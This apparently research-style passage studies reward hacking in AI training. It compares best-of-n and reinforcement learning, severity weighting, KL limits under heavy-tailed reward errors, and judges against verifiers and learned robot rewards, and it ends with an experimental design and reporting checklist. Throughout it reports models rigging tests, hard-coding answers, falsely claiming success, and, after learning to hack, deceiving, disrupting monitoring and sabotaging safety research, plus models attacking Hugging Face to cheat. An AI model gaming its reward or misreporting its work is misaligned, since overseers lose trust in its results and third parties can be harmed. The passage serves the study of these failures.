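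Best-of-n does not learn in this way. In the example above, the judge accepted about 21% of the starting policy's responses, and the claim of authority made up about 6% of the accepted responses. If every problem were alike, best-of-n would return the exploit in at most about 6% of cases, however many samples the developer drew. Reinforcement learning could keep raising the exploit's share until the policy produced nothing else. The two methods could therefore end at very different hack rates with the same policy, judge and exposure.

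### Weighting hacks by severity

Ranking policies by hack rate can give a different order than ranking them by hack rate and severity together. Suppose one policy hacks in 10% of runs and each hack loses 0.1 of the task's value, while another hacks in 2% of runs and loses 0.9 each time. Multiplying rate by loss gives an average loss per run of 0.010 for the first policy and 0.018 for the second, so the second does almost twice the damage despite hacking less often.

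The reversal depends on the number assigned to each severity level. If raters scored the mild hack 1 and the serious one 5 on a 1-to-5 scale, the two policies would tie. Labels such as "minor" and "severe" rank hacks but don't show how many minor ones equal a severe one, and the weighted rate can't be calculated without that ratio.

The kind of damage also matters, because the gap captures only some of it:

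- **Wasted reward.** A model that writes correct code and also rigs its tests earns reward for tampering, but the user still gets working code. The gap is zero.
- **Lower task quality.** A model that hard-codes the answers to visible examples gives the user a program that fails on other inputs. The gap records this loss.
- **Harm to third parties.** Rogero describes how OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently in an attempt to cheat on their tests. The gap between a test score and the quality of the answer does not include harm to the company attacked.

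Hacks that only waste reward in training can still do harm later. Rogero cites Anthropic's finding that after a model learned to reward hack, it became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. A severity score based only on immediate damage would leave out this later harm.

One way to measure severity is to label real cases. Rogero reports that the research organization Transluce looked for false claims of success and weakened oversight in users' coding sessions, and rated nearly 2% as "severe", meaning either flagrant or highly consequential. Under that definition, an obvious but harmless edit to a test could count as severe, and so could a subtle change that destroys data. Rogero also doesn't make clear whether the 2% is a share of all sessions or only of those with misconduct.

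Severity labels also need a measure of agreement between raters, and Rogero doesn't report one for Transluce's labels. Raw percent agreement would be misleading because severe cases are rare. Two raters who each independently called a random 2% of sessions severe would agree on about 96% of all sessions. A chance-corrected measure such as Krippendorff's alpha would show that they agreed no more than expected by chance. High agreement on whether a hack occurred, as in *BAITBENCH*, doesn't establish agreement on how serious it was.

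Researchers can avoid some of this judgment by building severity into the task. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports tests in which a model could hack only by causing serious harm and evading oversight. Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini hacked on more than half of these tasks, while GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hacked on fewer than 10%. GPT-5 had cheated on 76% of one set of impossible coding tasks, so a model that often commits mild hacks may still rarely commit harmful ones. However, the harmful tasks were synthetic, and the post warns that some models may have realized they were being tested.

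### When rare errors are very large

Severity also limits how much protection a KL budget can give. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al.) proves that heavy-tailed errors in the proxy reward allow a huge proxy gain at almost no KL divergence, and the minimum-KL formula shows why.

Suppose the base policy makes an error larger than x with probability 1/x². This is a heavy tail because the probability falls slowly as x grows. Now suppose the optimized policy makes such errors with probability H, with relative probabilities otherwise unchanged.

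| Error threshold x | Base probability | Optimized probability H | KL in nats | Rise in average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 0.13 | About 200 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.020 | About 2,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 0.01% | 0.0027 | About 20,000 |

Each row uses less KL than the one before and gains ten times as much proxy reward, because KL grows only with the logarithm of how rare a response was, while the error grows much faster. If the errors are independent of true quality, the favored responses are no better than average, so true reward does not change.

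When errors are normally distributed, by contrast, an error with a base probability of one in a trillion is only about 7 standard deviations above the mean, so raising that probability to 0.1% adds just 0.007 standard deviations to the average score. A policy therefore has to change many of its responses to achieve a large proxy gain, and doing so increases its KL divergence.

This result mainly concerns learned reward models, whose scores have no fixed maximum. A verifier that returns 0 or 1, or a judge that grades from 1 to 10, limits the size of a scoring error but not the harm a hack can cause. A KL divergence of 0.02 nats is enough to raise a hack's rate from one run in a trillion to one in a thousand, whether the hack edits a test file or breaks into another company's servers.

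## What can be compared when the tasks differ?

Across tasks, readers can compare the shapes of curves and the directions of effects, but not the sizes of gaps or the KL at which true reward peaks, because the kind of reward usually changes with the task. Researchers mostly study human approval on chat and summaries, AI judges on open-ended or rubric-graded answers, and verifiers on mathematics and code. Comparing results across these rewards therefore also means comparing different response lengths, base policy success rates and loopholes, any of which can change the result on its own.

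### How much the task alone can change

Response length varies even within a single paper. Ackermann and colleagues capped responses at 106 tokens in their experiments with learned reward models, at 768 on GSM8K and at 1,024 on MATH. At the same KL per token, a 1,024-token response would have about ten times the total KL of a 106-token one.

Whether a model games its reward can depend on how often it succeeds before training. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on their hard problems, of which the untrained model solved 16.6%, compared with 76.1% of the easy ones. If they had tested one judge on easy problems and another on hard ones, the second judge could have looked more vulnerable just because its problems were harder.

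Small changes to a task can also open or close a loophole. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to stack a red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores from camera images whether a robot has carried out its instruction. When the red cube was in the first of two positions and a near-red decoy was in the second, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%. With the cubes swapped and the same reward model and optimizer, that share fell from 18% to zero. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever cube was there.

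### An answer key against an AI judge

Ackermann and colleagues used the same task, GSM8K, for two of their three rewards. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on it. One reward gave up to 2 points for correctness by comparing the final answer with the answer key. The other replaced that comparison with a grade, rescaled to the same range, from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could read the correct answer. Both rewards also gave up to 3 points for formatting.

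The table gives accuracy on test problems after training. The paper proposes gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients to steer training away from policies whose reward changes sharply when their weights change slightly.

| Policy | Regularization | Trained with the answer key | Trained with the judge | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, initially 3.0% | None | 52.1% | 20.7% | 31.4 |
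| 0.5B | KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 20.0 |
| 0.5B | Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 41.0% | 15.2 |
| 1.5B, initially 37.5% | None | 72.9% | 1.9% | 71.0 |
| 1.5B | KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% | 16.9 |
| 1.5B | Gradient regularization | 75.7% | 67.8% | 7.9 |

Without regularization, the larger policy nearly doubled its accuracy when trained with the answer key but lost almost all of it when trained with the judge. With gradient regularization, its accuracy was only 8 points lower with the judge than with the answer key. So even on one task with one judge, how much worse the judge is than the answer key depends on the regularization.

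The team used the same training settings for both rewards but did not match KL, which they plot only for the summarization task.

The test also favors the answer key, because the accuracy measure and the rule-based reward check the same thing. Policies that gamed the judge produced extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and a rule-based check might have missed some of their correct answers. A stronger judge also did better. Without regularization, a 4-billion-parameter judge brought the smaller policy to about the same accuracy as the 1.5-billion-parameter judge did with gradient regularization. The results therefore show that this small judge was a much worse target than an answer key under the same training recipe, but they don't show that this is true of AI judges in general.

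### A verifier on open-ended requests

On mathematics problems, a correct final answer is most of what the user wants. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* tests a verifier on requests where it checks much less of what the user wants. Each request comes with constraints, such as including exactly five numbers, and the reward is the share of constraints the response satisfies. GPT-5.6 Sol separately rated response quality from 1 to 10. Across five models, training raised average constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered average quality from 4.5 to 3.0.

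In one task, the model had to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. Before training, it gave a short explanation that met the constraint and was rated 7 for quality. After training, it answered only "config", which also met the constraint but was rated 1. Among responses that passed both before and after training, quality fell by an average of 1.26 points. Part of verifiers' reputation for being hard to game therefore comes from the tasks researchers usually test them on.

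The paper also trained two of the models with a judge's bonus added to the verifier reward. Quality ended between 4.6 and 5.4, depending on the model and the judge. In three of the four cases, this was higher than under the paper's own method, which bases the bonus on the response's likelihood under the base policy. That method kept quality close to or above its starting level. This suggests that a judge's bonus can preserve qualities that a verifier doesn't measure.

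It does not show which of the two is easier to game on its own, because the verifier still supplied most of the reward: satisfying every constraint earned 1, while the bonus was only 0.1. The training judges also had an advantage because they used the same grading prompt as the final evaluation, although a different model gave the final grades.

All these runs used a KL coefficient of 0.001, and the paper does not report the KL they reached. Results at a single coefficient can also mislead. On the smallest model, training at 0.001 raised constraint satisfaction from 22.2% to 41.4% but lowered quality from 4.0 to 2.2. With a coefficient of 0.05, quality ended at its starting value of 4.0, but constraint satisfaction rose only to 23.0%. Training at 0.001 also shortened that model's responses from 485 to 152 tokens on average, so at the same KL per token, the shorter responses would have less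 than a third of the KL per response.

### Policies that moved equally far

Luo and colleagues measured how far their policies moved during training. In their drawer task, a robot must open the middle drawer, and opening the upper one instead is a wrong-object failure. They trained the same initial policy eight times against Robometer and eight times against the simulator's record of whether the robot completed the task. Every run used the same optimizer and 5,040 practice attempts.

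The policy generates each short sequence of movements by removing noise in five steps. The noise at each step is normally distributed with the same standard deviation, σ, under the trained and initial policies, so the KL for one decision is

KL = Σ ‖μ − μ₀‖²/(2σ²),

where μ and μ₀ are the two policies' means at each step and the sum covers all five steps. The policies trained against Robometer ended 2.46 nats per decision from the initial policy, and those trained on task completion ended 2.33 nats away. Success rose by 10.0 points with Robometer and 14.5 with task completion, while wrong-object failures rose by 10.2 and 1.9 points. If wrong-object failures grew in proportion to KL, the extra 0.13 nats would explain only about half a point of the 8.3-point difference.

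The optimizer adjusted its learning rate to target a fixed KL at each update, and the team calculated the total distance afterwards, so the final distances were not matched by design. The team also measured the distance at intermediate points in runs from a second initial policy, which gives curves for two rewards on one task. One reward was Robometer's score alone, and the other was that score multiplied by the score of a classifier trained on the simulator's labels.

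| Iteration | KL, Robometer | Success | Wrong-object failures | KL, combined reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 | 0.55 | +3.2 | −0.4 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 | 1.20 | +8.6 | −0.7 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 | 1.80 | +12.6 | −1.5 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 | 2.38 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

KL is measured in nats per decision, and changes in outcomes are in percentage points. Under Robometer, wrong-object failures kept increasing with KL, although success increased too. At 1.20 nats, the combined reward raised success about as much as Robometer did at 2.15 nats, without the extra wrong-object failures.

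This is the strongest evidence among the three studies that the reward itself caused the difference. But the control reward was the definition of success, so it couldn't be gamed. The experiment therefore measures how much worse the results are when a learned visual reward replaces the true one, and doesn't compare judges with verifiers.

The result doesn't extend to every learned visual reward either. A second such reward, RoboReward-8B, raised wrong-object failures by 11.6 points. Robometer itself raised them by only 1.9 points when the team re-rendered its images with every object not mentioned in the instruction returned to its initial place.

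### One pool of responses, several scorers

None of these studies compares a human-trained reward model, a judge and a verifier on one task at a known KL. Best-of-n makes such a comparison affordable, because every scorer can rank the same responses. Wang, Du and colleagues used this approach for learned reward models, with 256 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. An experiment covering all three kinds of reward could work as follows:

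1. Choose 1,000 mathematics problems with known answers, covering a range of difficulty.
2. Draw 256 responses to each problem from one base policy.
3. Score every response with a reward model trained on human comparisons of mathematics solutions, with an AI judge, and with a deliberately incomplete verifier.
4. Grade every response with a gold checker that plays no part in the selection.
5. For each scorer, calculate the average proxy and gold rewards under best-of-n for every n from 1 to 256.

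The three curves then share the same problems, base policy, response lengths, base success rate and available exploits.

The verifier has to miss something that the gold checker catches, or there would be no gap to measure. For example, the verifier could pass any response that contains the correct number anywhere, while the gold checker reads only the final boxed answer. A response that lists ten candidate answers could then pass the verifier and fail the gold checker. Since the experimenter decides how incomplete the verifier is, the experiment should include several versions of it, as well as several judges and reward models. With one scorer of each kind, any ranking would apply only to those three scorers.

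The gold checker needs testing too. Lyu and colleagues kept theirs hidden from the policy, and it agreed with a blind manual check on 195 of 200 responses. It marked the other five wrong because their answers, though correct, weren't in a box. A checker with this flaw would make a scorer that favors unboxed answers look worse than it is.

To calculate the curves, rank a prompt's N responses from the lowest proxy score to the highest. Response i wins a draw of n if the draw includes it and the other n − 1 responses all come from the i − 1 ranked below it. Its probability of winning is therefore

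w(i) = C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each response's gold reward by its weight and adding the results gives the expected gold reward of best-of-n. For instance, if only the second-highest of four responses is correct, accuracy is 25% for n = 1, 33% for n = 2, 25% for n = 3 and zero for n = 4.

This average covers every possible draw from the pool, so it has no resampling noise, but the pool is still a random sample. The top response has a weight of n/N, which is a quarter at n = 64 and 1 at n = 256. If there are no ties, each prompt therefore contributes a single response at n = 256, so an accuracy of 50% over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

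Tied responses should share their combined weight equally. If a responses score below a tied group and b score at or below it, the group's combined weight is

[C(b, n) − C(a, n)]/C(N, n).

The method multiplies this weight by the group's average gold reward. Suppose a judge gives its top grade to 40 of 256 responses, and 30 of those are correct. The group's weight is 94% at n = 16 and 100% at n = 256, so accuracy at n = 256 is 75%. If the code broke ties by order in the data file, this prompt's accuracy at n = 256 would be 0 or 100%, depending on whether the first top-graded response was correct. For a verifier, the method reproduces the pass-or-fail curves described earlier.

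Ties also limit KL under the judge, as they do under a verifier. On this prompt, the judge's KL cannot exceed ln(256/40), or 1.86 nats, while a reward model without ties reaches about 4.55 nats at n = 256. The team should therefore plot the results once against n and once against KL, accounting for ties when calculating KL.

Gold accuracy gives all three curves the same vertical unit without any rescaling of the proxies. The pool also gives the accuracy of a perfect scorer, which returns a correct response whenever the draw contains one. If c of the N responses are correct, that accuracy is

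1 − C(N − c, n)/C(N, n).

The distance between this ceiling and a scorer's curve is the accuracy lost to that scorer's mistakes.

The pool can also give early warning of particular exploits. Luo and colleagues show that under gentle optimization with a KL penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average proxy score is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures averaged 0.61 under Robometer, close to the 0.64 for successes and well above the overall average of 0.32. Predictions based on this rule held in all nine of the team's studies, and the team made seven of those predictions before training. In the mathematics experiment, researchers could apply the same test to wrong answers with neat formatting or to lists of candidate answers.

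### What direct human ratings would cost

The human curve in this design comes from a reward model because rating the whole pool would take 256,000 human ratings (1,000 × 256). At the $300 per 1,000 comparisons that Dubois and colleagues paid, those ratings would cost $76,800. At three minutes per rating, the limit in Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, they would take 12,800 hours. Pairwise comparisons wouldn't help much, since finding the best of 256 responses takes 255 comparisons.

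A smaller version could use 100 problems with 64 responses each, which would take 6,400 ratings, or 320 hours at the same speed. It would show how closely the reward model's curve follows the real raters' curve. But at n = 64 the standard error would be about 5 points, so the study would detect only large differences.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Best-of-n can only return a response from its pool, and a pool of 256,000 responses has a 23% chance of containing an exploit that occurs once in a million responses. Reinforcement learning could make such an exploit common after sampling it.

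Wang, Du and colleagues found a difference of this kind. Under best-of-n, formatting contributed nothing to the growth of the gap between proxy and gold reward. When they trained a Qwen policy against a Qwen reward model, formatting's share of the gap's growth rose from −20% at step 100 to 35% at step 600.

Luo and colleagues compared training with reweighting, which changes how often the initial policy's existing behaviors occur but cannot create new ones. For Robometer, the rise in wrong-object failures predicted from reweighting was 7.2 points, and the actual rise after training was 10.2. The extra 3 points could come from new behavior, but they are within the margin of error. For the second initial policy, the predicted and actual rises were almost identical, at 3.9 and 3.8 points.

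In a matched reinforcement learning arm, the team would train the base policy from the pool experiment against each scorer, with several runs per scorer and the same optimizer, problems and batch size. If the rewards had different scales, a KL penalty with the same coefficient would restrain some runs more than others, so the simplest design omits it. The runs would still reach a given KL at different steps, so the team should save checkpoints often, estimate each one's KL on the same unseen problems, and interpolate to compare gold accuracy at equal KL.

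Every scorer should also grade every policy's responses, as the reward models did in Wang, Du and colleagues' study. This would show whether an exploit learned from the judge also raises the reward model's score.

### What to report, and what carries over

Few teams will run the full experiment, but others can compare a study more easily if it reports:

- proxy reward and true reward as separate curves, so that readers can calculate the gap in another unit or ignore it
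- the KL for whole responses, the estimator used, and which policy it is measured from
- n for best-of-n, with the number of samples in the pool and the treatment of ties
- response length throughout training, which in one of Wang, Du and colleagues' cases grew from 218 to 847 tokens
- the base policy's pass rate on the same problems, ideally by difficulty
- the definition of a hack, the detector, and whether the rate counts responses, attempts or whole runs

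Some comparisons between tasks are reasonable even without matched experiments. True reward fell by 36 points of accuracy when Ackermann and colleagues trained the larger policy against a judge on mathematics, and by 1.5 points on a 10-point quality scale when *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* trained models against a verifier on open-ended requests. Each result shows that optimizing against that reward can do more harm than good. They do not show which reward is worse, because the two drops have no common measure.

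The shape of a curve can also be compared across tasks, provided the studies cover enough optimization to show it. A curve that levels off by 4 nats may still fall at 10. Gaming can occur without any fall, as in Wahi's production example and the drawer task.

Readers can also compare the direction of an effect within each study, such as whether a larger judge or more preference data delays the peak. If the direction is the same on summaries, medical questions and mathematics, the effect probably does not depend on one task.

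A control policy trained on the true reward makes results from different tasks somewhat easier to compare, because subtracting its results removes changes that any training on that task would cause. The subtraction doesn't remove differences in the loopholes each task offers. Compared with such controls, training against Robometer added 8.3 points of wrong-object failures in the drawer task, 68.8 points in one stacking arrangement, and none when the cubes were swapped.
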